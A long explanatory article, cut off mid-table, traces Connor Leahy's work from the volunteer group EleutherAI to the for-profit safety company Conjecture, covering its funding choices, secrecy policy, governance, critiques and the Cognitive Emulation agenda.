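# Connor Leahy on for-profit AI safety work, from EleutherAI to Conjecture and ControlAI

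## Volunteer safety research at EleutherAI, 2020 to early 2022

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher and campaigner who has worked on AI safety in several kinds of organisation. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that built large language models and gave them away. In 2022 he launched Conjecture, a London company funded by investors, and in 2026 he became US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development. His public statements over those years bear on who should pay for research that makes AI safer and what the payer gets in return.

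Much of that research concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its makers intend. People in the field distinguish it from capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do and the research that makes them able to do more. The two are hard to separate, because anyone who wants to study a powerful model needs one, and someone has to pay for the computers it requires.

Members of a volunteer group work unpaid in their spare time, and sponsors lend equipment in return for goodwill or a useful by-product, but nobody can order a volunteer to finish a job. A grant-funded nonprofit pays salaries with money from foundations or rich donors, who own no part of it and take no profit but decide whether to renew the grant. A venture-backed company sells part of itself to venture capitalists, who invest in young firms hoping that a few will grow enormously. It may be able to raise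 more money and hire faster, but its investors expect it to become very valuable, which normally requires selling a product or service. A for-profit safety company is owned by its founders and investors, and its stated purpose is to reduce the risks of AI.

### A hobby project with borrowed computers

EleutherAI began as a reaction to GPT-3, a language model that the American company OpenAI described in a paper in mid-2020. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered access through an API, an online service that let users send text to the model and receive text back.

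On a Discord chat server, Leahy suggested, not very seriously, that it would be fun to build a copy. Another member replied "this but unironically", according to *Year One* (2021), EleutherAI's anniversary history. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020, according to its website. It was the height of the pandemic, and they didn't expect to get far.

They got further than that. The releases up to early 2022 were these:

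| Release | Date | Size | Main hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Pile (training text) | 1 January 2021 | about 800 gigabytes | none needed for training |
| GPT-Neo | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | Google's chips |
| GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 6 billion parameters | Google's chips |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion parameters | CoreWeave's chips |

Stella Biderman, a mathematician who became one of the group's leading members, later told the US Senate in a written statement that three of its models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world on release. In June 2021, however, Leahy said that one or two models larger than GPT-Neo were already public, though he doubted their quality.

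Leahy told the podcaster Jim Rutt on 4 June 2021 that "Eleuther has no budget", according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*, a rough text that neither man revised. The group raised no money and turned down cash donations because, he said, "we don't want weird incentives". It accepted labour and computing time, and Leahy guessed the computing time was worth millions of dollars.

Google supplied the first computing power through a programme that gives researchers free use of its TPUs, chips designed for AI. The team calculated that training a model the size of GPT-3 would take more than two years on that allowance. In December 2020, EleutherAI received an offer from CoreWeave, a US cryptocurrency miner that also rented out GPUs, the graphics chips on which much AI training runs. Under the terms Biderman announced to members in January 2021, neither side would pay the other.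 CoreWeave would provide the hardware, and EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", produce a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

CoreWeave still benefited. Leahy said in June 2021 that the volunteers were testing its hardware, and the company would have a free model to offer its customers. VentureBeat reported in January 2021, in *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, that EleutherAI planned no commercial API of its own but expected CoreWeave and others to set up services. There is little sign that this influenced the research, since the group had meant to shrink the model and publish the weights anyway. But the arrangement left EleutherAI dependent on a supplier. In January 2021 the founders hoped to deliver a GPT-3-like model as soon as August. By June they were waiting for chips during a global shortage,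 and the model released in February 2022 was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

### The case for giving the models away

EleutherAI's members often had to explain why people worried about powerful models would release one. Their fullest explanation from the period is *Why Release a Large Language Model*, a blog post that was online by July 2021. The post is a collective statement, but Leahy made most of the same points in interviews.

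In June 2021 Leahy guessed that there was a 10 to 30 percent chance that the first AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would simply be a very large GPT-style model. If so, existing models are early, fairly harmless versions of the dangerous system, and safety research on them may apply to it. GPT-3 had been around for a year without catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of its size couldn't end the world.

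Much of that research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers can't do interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, through a connection that only passes text back and forth. Some behaviours also appear only in large models. Leahy said that his safety research had stalled because small models were too messy to show the things he wanted to study, and most academics couldn't afford a large one.

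The group argued that most of the harm from release had already happened, estimating in its post that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 came when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that an existing design kept improving as it got bigger, so anyone with enough money could build a similar model. OpenAI itself expected a lead of at most about six months over imitators. The post lists six large models that other well-funded developers had already built in the United States, South Korea and China. Withholding weights would deprive academics of a model without stopping a hostile government that could train its own.

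In April 2022, Leahy wrote in a question-and-answer thread, *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022), that access to model weights would help interpretability and alignment research more than it would do harm by bringing artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. In July 2021, Leahy already expected it in five to fifteen years.

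EleutherAI did not argue that everything should be open. The 2021 post says that the group would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what it might do. In 2019, Leahy had built a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and threatened to publish it, but decided against it after hearing OpenAI's reasons for caution. He told Rutt that he had been wrong to shame people with reasonable security concerns.

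The 99 percent is a guess, and the claim that the only secret was that it could be done is hard to reconcile with what Leahy said later. In 2022, on *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, Deep Dive AI, he recalled that when EleutherAI started, perhaps a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build such models, all of them inside large corporations. He compared the work to alchemy, full of tricks one had to know. If so, the GPT-3 paper had revealed that such a model could be built but only part of how to build it, and EleutherAI was revealing some of the rest by publishing its code and training newcomers in the open. Nvidia, Microsoft and Facebook were also publishing training code, which Leahy credited with making the engineering easier, and it is hard to say how much EleutherAI added to that.

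### What Leahy said about companies

Leahy said very little in these years about whether a company could do safety research for profit. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* includes the topic lists for two long interviews from November 2020 and January 2021. The topics range from decision theory to mindfulness, and include the idea that large corporations are intelligent systems with no stop function, and where European AI startups get funding. Neither list has an entry on commercial safety work.

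In June 2021 Leahy told Rutt that he had stopped trusting OpenAI, that it had gone "way too hard commercial" with GPT-3, and that many of the people he most admired there had left, including much of the safety team. He saw its cap on investors' returns as a sign of good faith, though he found the limit, which he remembered as a hundred times their stake, ludicrously high. He said the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done was to tell the world that scaling worked, which sped up a race towards more powerful AI without enough safety research.

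The sharpest remark about profit from this period came from EleutherAI as a group, which warned in its July 2021 anniversary history that for-profit entities have "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". The release post is equally critical of companies that put a model behind a paid API and call that a contribution to safety.

While volunteering at EleutherAI, Leahy earned his living as one of the first employees of Aleph Alpha, a for-profit German startup that planned to build large GPT-type models and sell their services. In July 2021, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, he compared its ambitions to those of a European OpenAI, only "more upfront about commercial interests", and said that he tried to keep the two jobs separate. His refusal of money at EleutherAI therefore seems to reflect a judgement about how it would affect a group of volunteers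 rather than a general objection to business.

### Did EleutherAI speed things up?

Critics say EleutherAI did what Leahy blamed OpenAI for. By showing that hobbyists could train large models, and then publishing data, code and weights, it may have drawn more people into building such models and added to race dynamics, the pressure on developers to move faster and take less care because their competitors are doing so. In the April 2022 thread, Leahy acknowledged that people he had consulted about his new company had already raised concerns about its founders' history with EleutherAI.

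Critics of Leahy argued in 2023 that EleutherAI had been pivotal in the creation of Stability AI, a London company that raised about $100 million and became known for Stable Diffusion, an image generator it released openly in August 2022. They said Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, had been active on EleutherAI's Discord server and had recruited much of his first team there. Stability credited EleutherAI with supporting the first version of Stable Diffusion. Mostaque said in February 2023 that EleutherAI had more or less split in two, with the capabilities people at Stability and the alignment people at Conjecture.

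EleutherAI's models were never at the frontier of AI capabilities. Soon after the GPT-NeoX-20B paper came out, a member commenting on the poll *How harmful are improvements in AI* argued that, partly for that reason, the group's contribution to AGI capabilities was very small, and that alignment research might need large models to make progress. Leahy made the same case in the announcement that CoreWeave published for the model in early 2022. He named spam, fake grassroots campaigns and chatbot addiction as harms such models could already cause, but said that the benefits for safety research "outweigh the risks".

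Looking back in July 2022, when he was running Conjecture, Leahy responded at more length to what he considered misconceptions about EleutherAI. He said that engineers at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the lesson of GPT-3 very quickly, and that the alignment community was the last to notice. As evidence that EleutherAI had been beneficial, he cited David Bau's laboratory, which had used GPT-J in research on editing the knowledge stored in a model, and the safety group Redwood Research, which had worked with GPT-Neo. Four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI had gone into alignment. He acknowledged that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was. On the Open Source Initiative's podcast that year, he also said that some of the group's downstream effects "may not have been a good idea", without saying which.

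The studies are the sort of work predicted in the 2021 argument, and they answer the complaint about weights better than the one about people. A 6-billion-parameter model taught the big laboratories little they didn't know, but EleutherAI had no say in what strangers built after using its open server to learn how to train large models. Leahy also said that EleutherAI had found at least two capability advances before anyone else and kept them quiet for a time, which he offered as proof that the group could keep a secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In this case, people who set out to understand models also found ways to make them stronger, a risk that Conjecture later wrote a secrecy rule to contain.

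### The limits of spare time

The reason Leahy gave for wanting a paid team was mostly practical. In July 2022, he said that EleutherAI's volunteers were brilliant, but that getting anything finished was like herding cats. They worked for fun, so tedious tasks such as fixing bugs and collecting data often didn't get done. The problem got worse once the pandemic eased and members had jobs and a social life to go back to, because nobody wanted to spend two hours after work on somebody else's broken code.

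The group's own history from 2021 supports some of this. The first GPT-Neo models sat on hard drives for months before the group released them, because members regarded them as practice runs and had moved on to the next codebase. GPT-J was in effect Ben Wang's side project. Leahy said in July 2021 that Wang had done almost all the work, which shows how much depended on one person's free time.

EleutherAI's rule against money also ended in late 2021, when Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the software platform GitHub, offered to help and gave the group a cash donation. By then Leahy was trying to do his own research inside the group and found that it wasn't working. He credited EleutherAI with the hands-on knowledge of large models that he and Black took to Conjecture, which would pay people to do the dull parts of the work.

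## Why Leahy chose a for-profit company in 2022

The idea of starting a company came up early in EleutherAI's life, but Leahy put it aside. In the autumn of 2021, Nat Friedman, the GitHub chief executive who gave EleutherAI money, met him for coffee in Germany, asked whether he had ever thought of founding a company, and invited him to the San Francisco Bay Area. Leahy also saw the trip as an excuse to meet grant-makers who funded AI safety research, so he had both investment and grants in mind before he chose.

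Leahy founded Conjecture in London with Sid Black, his colleague from EleutherAI, and Gabriel Alfour. The company introduced itself in a post on 8 April 2022 (Conjecture, 2022). Its investors included Friedman, the technology investor Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison of the payments company Stripe, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Arthur Breitman of the cryptocurrency project Tezos, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

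The founders wrote that, of the options they had considered, a for-profit company with products on the market was the best way to reach their goals. It would let them raise money quickly while leaving them free to expand alignment research. If many investors were interested, they could pick those who supported the mission, and they could offer researchers the security to develop an idea over several years. They also kept "complete control of the company". In a footnote, they promised to ask many researchers in the field about a product's risks before releasing it.

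### The argument as a list of premises

Leahy gave most of the reasoning afterwards, in the question session that adamShimi, a researcher at the company, opened on the web forum LessWrong on 9 and 10 April, and in a podcast interview that July. He never set it out as a list, but his answers fit together roughly like this:

1. AGI may arrive within about five years. Leahy thought that even a 30 percent chance of this was enough to plan around.
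2. Alignment is hard, and nobody knows which approach will work. Research therefore has to grow fast, with many teams trying unrelated ideas.
3. Fast growth takes a sum of about eight digits at the start. Grant-makers would not generally give that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas, and they attached more strings than venture capitalists did.
4. Existing models are already good enough to support profitable business software.
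5. A separate team can build this software without drawing much on the research staff.
6. The founders control the company, so they can spend what it earns on alignment.

If all six hold, product sales fund more safety research than the company could otherwise afford, and selling the products doesn't require advancing the state of the art.

In July Leahy called the choice of a for-profit "very much utilitarian" and named some further benefits. A company could hire more easily and sustain itself over the long term, and success would feed back into growth. He complained that effective altruists treated the nonprofit as the default and overlooked its drawbacks. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, and its donors fund much of AI safety.)

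Leahy wrote in April that he wanted Conjecture to grow so that, in five years, it could reliably and repeatedly turn a billion dollars into many capable teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own line of alignment research.

Two of these reasons are in tension. Short timelines favour whichever funder can pay soonest, and Leahy wrote that he might well have chosen differently if his timelines had been longer and the venture money had come with more conditions. Long-term sustainability matters most if AGI is a long way off. The two can be reconciled, since someone who sees a 30 percent chance of AGI within five years also sees a 70 percent chance that it takes longer, and may want an organisation that lasts. But a company that has to finish its main work in five years must also find customers within the first two or three, and in April 2022 Conjecture hadn't chosen a product.

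### Donors and their conditions

Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, asked in the thread why Conjecture needed products or outside investors when effective altruist donors such as FTX seemed to have plenty of money. Less than six weeks earlier, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) had written in *Announcing the Future Fund* that a new fund of the FTX Foundation planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle spend up to $1 billion. Leahy replied that the fund had not existed when he and his co-founders were starting out, which is correct if they started in late 2021. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, which would have put a nonprofit that relied on the fund for its budget in serious trouble. Conjecture was still partly exposed to that risk, because Bankman-Fried was one of its investors.

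His account of the other grant-makers is harder to check because it rested on his own conversations, and he didn't say in the thread what conditions they attached to their funding. The grants can be compared in size with those to Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose main early project began only in August 2021. By July 2022 it had received more than $9.4 million from one large foundation, Open Philanthropy, which then recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. When Open Philanthropy later added $5.3 million, it dated the $10.7 million round to August 2022.

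A young alignment group could get close to an eight-figure grant at about the time Leahy was looking. Critics who reviewed Conjecture in 2023 put its venture funding at $10 million, about as much as Redwood got from its first grants. Leahy had written only that grant-makers were "generally" not interested in such sums, and that this seemed to be changing. Redwood's example doesn't prove that grant-makers would have backed his team, but it suggests that venture capital in 2022 offered him speed and control more than extra money.

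Leahy told Perez that the case for products was "a contingent truth, not an absolute one", and that Conjecture's strategy would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX contracted it for $200 million a year of alignment work. That was twice the minimum the FTX fund intended to give all its grantees in 2022, and over five years it would equal the billion dollars of Leahy's long-term aim. No safety donor was likely to pay that much to a company a few months old, so the condition is better evidence of the scale he had in mind than of when he would reconsider.

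### Selling software without joining the race

Perez also objected that products take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and that profitable ones are especially likely to accelerate race dynamics.

Leahy said Conjecture would sell software as a service, which customers use online and pay for by subscription. Its product developers would connect to the company's own language models through an internal API, much as outside customers connected to GPT-3, and would need little help from the engineers who trained the models. He expected most of the products to be fairly boring tools that made some business task more efficient. Conjecture planned to spend the first few months on infrastructure and models, then build several prototypes and develop the most popular. Leahy wasn't worried about finding a product worth developing, saying that economic opportunities in AI were "falling from the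 sky like candy".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and enormous numbers of people took to a model only somewhat better than GPT-3, so the demand was real. But Leahy also needed Conjecture, a small London company that would not compete on the quality of its models, to win enough of that market to pay for research. When he forecast this in April 2022, the company had no sales to support it.

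The claim that products would not interfere with the research was shakier, because it could fail gradually. When asked how Conjecture differed from Redwood, Leahy said he believed Redwood used only publicly available models, and he gave three reasons for Conjecture to train its own: researchers would have full control over their experiments, they could study behaviour that appears only near the state of the art, and such models would make for better products. Research and products would therefore share models, as well as the engineers and computers that produced them. Decisions about which model to train next or what to fix first could come to favour customers even if nobody changed teams. When a commenter asked what percentage of staff would work on products and what percentage on safety, Leahy replied that the two wouldn't compete for people and gave no figure. If he had set a target share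 of staff or computing time, he could have checked later whether the balance had shifted.

On racing, he said competition on capabilities was extremely steep and not in Conjecture's interest. In his view, keeping up with the general pace of progress would be more than enough to build new products, and there was room for many more companies to do the same and "turn a massive profit". He thus answered the charge that Conjecture meant to overtake the leading laboratories. He didn't fully answer Perez, because keeping up with a field that is speeding up takes better models and more computing every year, and a company can add to the pressure on others without being in the lead. Staying behind the frontier on purpose was also difficult in practice. Most of the models near it were private, as Leahy pointed out in the same thread, so Conjecture couldn't always tell whether a training trick it had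 found was already known elsewhere.

A commenter, Ofer, pointed out that Conjecture's website described it as "an artificial general intelligence company" while also promising to avoid dangerous races, and asked how it would prove to other developers that it wasn't competing with them. Leahy called the wording "overzealous" and said it would be changed, explaining that Conjecture took AGI seriously but did not aim to bring it about sooner. He had no concrete proposal for proving this beyond saying so in public and acting accordingly, and he invited suggestions. He acknowledged that some of the people he had consulted also had misgivings about the company's for-profit status. He treated the community's approval as useful but not decisive evidence.

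### Non-disclosure by default

Conjecture's main safeguard against speeding up AI was non-disclosure by default, a rule that kept research inside the company until a review found it safe to publish. Leahy argued that a model that does what its user wants is also more useful, and that alignment researchers may stumble on a way to train one several times more efficiently. He compared the rule to wearing a seatbelt. He expected to publish most of the work, especially on interpretability, but wanted the precaution because nobody can take back a discovery once it is out.

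EleutherAI had also kept some things secret, but this took special effort on its open server, and Leahy said the group had difficulty with it. At Conjecture, work stayed private unless the company made the effort to publish it. The company also would not release its models by default, though it might make exceptions after consulting outside researchers.

Leahy also wanted to remove the social penalty for raising safety concerns. He had heard that safety staff at DeepMind wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how to get more out of a training budget, and that capabilities researchers had pushed back. He said Conjecture employees should face no penalty for raising such a concern, including in promotions.

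The written rules followed on 29 July 2022 in Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which defines an infohazard as information that would help others build AGI sooner. Staff had to label each project secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project, while named groups could share a private one. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities had to start as secret. Staff could publish private work only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. The company was still recruiting these outsiders, and gave as examples Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two well-known alignment researchers who often disagree.

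The policy includes a short calculation of why a company can't simply trust its employees. If each person independently keeps every secret with probability *p*, then *n* people all do so with probability *pⁿ*. For 30 people the results are:

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture also said that safety research needed an organisation that could control who knew what and where people worked, and that this was a major reason for founding one instead of getting EleutherAI more computers. Leahy's complaints about unfinished volunteer work only hint at this reason. It is an argument for employment contracts and a chain of command, but a nonprofit can have both.

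Secrecy made Conjecture harder to trust. Leahy had told Ofer that he hoped its alignment research would speak for itself, but outsiders could judge only the part they were allowed to see. The rules also covered leaks but included little about how secret information could be used. One example of a presumed infohazard is outsiders learning that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster. A method like that is valuable to a company selling AI software, and more valuable if rivals don't know about it. Conjecture would then have both safety and commercial reasons to stay silent, and an outsider couldn't tell which was behind its silence.

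### Who could hold the founders to it

The for-profit plan depended on the founders remaining free to put research first, and on paper they had protected that freedom thoroughly. They held a supermajority of the voting shares. Leahy held the only board seat, with a triple vote that would let him outvote two other directors if the board grew. He said the founders had told investors they never wanted to give up control, even if the company went public. Ofer asked whether shareholders could sue if Conjecture acted against their financial interests. Leahy replied by describing the votes and board seats, which did not settle the question.

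These arrangements protected the mission from investors. A commenter called Chinese Room asked what would protect it from the founders if Conjecture built the first aligned AGI and acquired immense power. Leahy first said that anyone having an aligned AGI would be a tremendous win compared with the likely alternatives. He then conceded that there was "no actual functioning reliable mechanism" by which people could guarantee their alignment to each other. He said he would bind himself irrevocably if he could, but he regarded most attempts at this as security theatre. He offered his record and a pledge to stay in control of the company.

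The answer is candid, but it sets a very high standard, and imperfect constraints can still be worth having. A year earlier, Leahy had taken OpenAI's cap on investors' returns as a sign of good faith, even though the cap was loose, yet Conjecture announced no cap of its own. The secrecy policy concentrated authority in the same way. Leahy was the coordinator with access to every secret project, and he decided whether an employee had leaked something on purpose. If Leahy himself was under suspicion, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside help.

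One reader of the July interview, who had worked at a nonprofit in the American defence industry, thought people were making too much of the legal form. That nonprofit had a highly paid chief executive, was under pressure to raise revenue, and competed with companies such as Raytheon for the same customers. The reader argued that if a for-profit has only a few investors and none of them presses for profits, as the reader assumed was true of Conjecture, the difference comes down mostly to tax and regulation. Leahy described the investors slightly differently, writing in April that, more than profitability, "our investors are looking for progress".

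An investor without a vote can still decline to invest again. Fortune's *The new extreme in founder friendly deals* (2025) describes how this works in an article about a much larger AI startup, whose founder, Mira Murati, had obtained unusual control of its board. Founders have to keep earning such terms, because investors in the next round ask for more conventional governance if the company's performance is mediocre. One venture capitalist told Fortune that Murati's arrangement was rare. Leahy's promise of control was therefore true of the shares in April 2022, but it was only a forecast for later rounds. It would hold as long as Conjecture either earned enough not to need new money or did well enough to set the terms.

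In April, Leahy predicted that a shortage of talent would limit Conjecture's growth far more than anything else. By July, a single hiring post had brought in many good applications, about one in three by his estimate. He had people he wanted to hire, projects for them and managers to supervise them, but not enough funding to hire them.

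## Conjecture's search for money, products and results, 2022 to 2025

Conjecture sought money to hire more people mainly from donors, although Leahy said he preferred venture capital. In August 2022 the company was privately discussing its plans with the FTX Future Fund and about 15 regrantors, people who could direct some of the fund's money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Twelve days later, Leahy, Black and colleagues published *Conjecture* (2022), a retrospective on the company's first eight months. They wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". The engineers had built good tools for running and studying language models, but the founders saw these only as a means to an end. The interpretability team had proposed analysing networks in terms of polytopes, geometric regions in the space of a network's activity, instead of single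 neurons, but the founders called the practical use of this "negligible". *Simulators*, a popular essay that described GPT-like models as simulators of many possible characters, had taken months and hadn't helped researchers who already knew such models well. The Refine incubator had taught its five participants a lot about the field but fell short of its goal of producing radically new research plans, and Conjecture dropped it.

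This is a harsh verdict on eight months' work by a new laboratory. The founders said they held themselves to an unusual standard because they expected to have so little time, and they planned to work in faster cycles. Alex Flint, commenting on the retrospective, doubted that faster cycles suited alignment research, since the people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have thought about the problem for long periods.

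### The first revision

The founders regretted putting donors first when raising money. Courting the established alignment funders had taken much longer than they expected and used up senior staff's time. They had also spent a few months shaping their research so that funders could follow it, which slowed the research down. They thought it would have been wiser to build products earlier and focus more on venture capital.

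Leahy's first public revision of the 2022 plan therefore moved it further towards commerce. The founders still accepted the argument for a for-profit company and thought their mistake was not acting on it sooner. The months they lost to donors support what Leahy had said about grant-makers' conditions. But investors also want evidence, usually a product that people pay for. Changing funders would shift some of Conjecture's effort from making its research presentable to making its software sell.

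The founders mentioned only "recent events", without naming FTX, and wrote that alignment funding had been tight even before then. Still, FTX's bankruptcy made the change more urgent, because the company lost both a backer and a possible donor.

The shortage of money also led the founders to concentrate on a single research agenda, although they still believed in backing many unrelated ideas at once. This was a serious setback for their original argument, in which venture money was mainly meant to pay for that breadth.

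Ben Pace, whose San Francisco Bay Area offices the team had visited, was uneasy about the products. He wrote in a comment that he wasn't sure, but they sounded "potentially like the beginning of the end". Every successful product would help show how profitable machine learning could be. He also thought Conjecture might need three to five years of focused effort to become clearly profitable, and that it would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. If his estimate was right, a company planning for AGI within about five years would spend most of that time becoming profitable. Pace could imagine an ethical version, in which Conjecture sold a product without AI branding in a small market it could own, and earned only as much revenue as it needed. He added that the team had turned out more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected.

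### A transcription tool

By November 2022 Conjecture had a small product team and some early demonstrations. It was setting up a separately branded product arm, Lemma Labs, which would build many prototypes quickly and let outside users try them. The founders said the product team would use the company's existing infrastructure without taking resources from research. They also repeated their promise not to build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of products.

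Conjecture released its first public product, an automatic transcription service for consumers called Verbalize, in early 2023. Two anonymous writers, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, assessed it that June in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They found it easy to use but, as far as they could tell, no more powerful than free models such as OpenAI's Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison. They did not think Verbalize had yet been a commercial success, and several companies already sold similar services.

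Verbalize was the kind of boring, useful software that Leahy had forecast, and a transcription service seems unlikely to have brought AGI closer. But Verbalize also showed a weakness in the forecast, because Conjecture had promised to stay behind the leading laboratories and so couldn't win customers by having the best model. It needed another advantage, such as a better design, a neglected market or a technique that nobody else had.

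### Cognitive Emulation

The single agenda Conjecture chose was meant to provide such a technique. In February 2023, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* announced a plan to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A system is boundable if its makers can know in advance what it cannot do. The company withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could.

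Leahy explained the idea, known as CoEm, more fully in June, on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg. If someone who can't write code asks GPT-4 for a program, they can't tell whether it does what they asked. They can ask the model for an explanation, but it may give a plausible one unrelated to how it wrote the code, and a different one if asked again. A CoEm system would deliver the program with a record of the steps that actually led to it. The user could follow each step and see what fact or inference it rested on.

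Such a system would combine language models with ordinary software. Leahy thought it possible because human engineering already works this way. He didn't fully understand his own computer, but some engineer or textbook could explain each part of it, and no step in its design required superhuman thought. Greenberg objected that scientists often make intuitive leaps they can't explain. Leahy largely agreed, and expected language models to supply most of the intuition needed. But he thought people overrated such leaps, because most science and engineering happens on paper, between people and in institutions.

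Leahy said CoEm would not solve alignment. The system would do what its user told it to, including harmful things. It would be a powerful tool whose limits people understood, and they could use it to produce "massive amounts of economic value" and speed up research, including alignment research.

This brought safety and sales much closer together than in the 2022 plan. Verbalize could help safety only by earning money for research. CoEm would be both the research and the product, because businesses that automate their paperwork and researchers who worry about losing control of AI both want to know what a system did and why. The drawback was that if CoEm didn't work, Conjecture would have no research result and little to sell.

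Leahy also described a danger that would make the strongest versions difficult to sell. He expected any system of this type to be brittle, and thought that people could often make it more powerful by removing its safety limits. Someone might run it in a loop and tell it to invent a dangerous technology, and then the guarantees would no longer hold. He thought a laboratory with such a system should protect it with the security of a nation-state, because a leak could kill everyone. Conjecture could still sell weaker versions, but safety and profit would then overlap most for systems that posed little danger, and less as systems became more powerful.

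Readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong asked whether the systems could compete with ordinary deep learning and whether users would prefer them. One suggested that if not, the plan might work only if lawmakers banned the alternatives. Another had sharply lowered their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that a small organisation is most useful when it makes components others can adopt, as Conjecture had done with interpretability, and that CoEm was so separate from other people's work that it would matter only if the company was extraordinarily successful. A third saw this separateness as a merit, because few groups were trying anything so different. Several asked for a concrete research path.

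Much of the earlier research team left around this time. The two people who had published *Simulators* under the pseudonym janus did so in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers followed after the turn to CoEm. They included Lee Sharkey, who had led a December 2022 report on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that separate the overlapping features inside a larger one. In the team's test on artificial data, a very simple version recovered the features the researchers had put there. The report was one of Conjecture's more useful results. It appeared three weeks after the founders had judged their progress so harshly, and the company was about to drop that line of work. Other laboratories later used the method widely.

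### The dispute over the business model

The anonymous critique of June 2023 also examined how Conjecture meant to balance profit and safety. Besides the $10 million in funding, it reported at least 22 staff and estimated that a third of them worked on products. According to the critique, Conjecture had tried to raise a further round as an alignment research organisation from investors connected with effective altruism, but the round largely failed and the company returned to venture capital. This fits the founders' regrets about the time they had spent on donors, though they described the change as a lesson learned, while the critics attributed it to being turned down.

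Venture capitalists owned about a third of the company, the critics believed, while the founders kept most of the votes. Conjecture would nevertheless need to show investors a path to profit before it could raise more. The critics traced what might happen next:

1. Conjecture finds a product that sells.
2. A competitor copies it and builds a better version on a stronger model.
3. To keep up, Conjecture must either train stronger models itself, which adds to the race, or rent them from a leading laboratory, which gives that laboratory revenue.

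They thought the first of these responses was likely if product development stalled. They also expected any successful product to attract more investment to AI as a whole. Even so, they considered Conjecture a much smaller risk than Anthropic, a far larger AI company that was also founded with safety as its stated purpose.

The critics suggested a safeguard called "springing governance". Voting control would pass from the founders to a board of outside advisers at a set trigger, such as signs that AGI was imminent or total investment above a certain sum. Investors and founders would keep their financial shares. The proposal addressed the lack of any reliable check on the founders, which Leahy had acknowledged in 2022. Its weak point is the trigger. An investment threshold is easy to check, but a company that struggles to raise money may never reach it. Signs of AGI are closer to the real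 concern, but someone has to decide when they have appeared, and the founders would have a reason to delay that decision. One commenter doubted the critics' claim that such a transfer would make the company more robust, and asked them to justify it.

Conjecture's leaders called the document a "hit piece" and said it contained inaccuracies, relied on private discussions and criticised strategies they had already abandoned. The critics replied that more than 90 percent of it came from public information and their own impressions. The leaders agreed that their research output had been weak, as they themselves had written. They offered to answer questions about their plans if the critics rewrote the piece.

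On profit, they told the critics that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, "because they want to", not because investors demanded it. They said anyone who cared about the race should oppose those companies and push for a ban. This fits the founders' insistence on keeping control, since it implies that a company's leaders matter more than its investors. It does not, however, answer the critics' question. Ambition may be enough to start a race without investors, but a company with better intentions may still compromise when it needs money. They did not explain what Conjecture would do if a competitor copied its product.

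Commenters also disagreed about the investors. One, who had spoken to current and former staff, said the investors were fairly sympathetic to the mission and that individuals investing their own money often had motives besides profit. Another replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists wanted a return until someone showed otherwise. Neither could settle the matter from outside the company. Critics also thought Conjecture had hired too quickly, before it had a promising line of research, but one reader argued that even staying slightly behind the state of the art required many engineers. That argument supports the hiring, but it also means that Conjecture's promise not to lead the race would be expensive to keep.

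### The AI that businesses want

On 15 February 2024, Leahy (2024) marked the company's second anniversary with a review in *Conjecture*. He wrote that most of what the company had tried hadn't worked, but that after many months of dead ends it had found something. Conjecture was now "all in" on CoEm. It had 20 people, roughly as many as the critics had counted eight months earlier, so the rapid growth of 2022 had stopped.

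Leahy's commercial claim was stronger than anything he had said in 2022. He said CoEm was "the AI businesses actually want to buy", because companies wanted software that carried out instructions exactly. Conjecture would break a task into simple building blocks, perform each with "perfect accuracy" and combine them. Such reliability matters for long tasks, because if each of ten steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, about one run in ten will fail. Leahy reported that the company was working with its first enterprise customers and wanted a few more. He did not name the customers or say how much they paid, and he did not publish test results to support the accuracy claim.

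By the end of the year the plan looked longer and less certain. On 2 December, Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *Conjecture*, set out a roadmap for 2025 and beyond with five phases:

| Phase | What Conjecture planned | State in December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Infrastructure | Tactics, a platform for writing and running AI programs | open to early testers |
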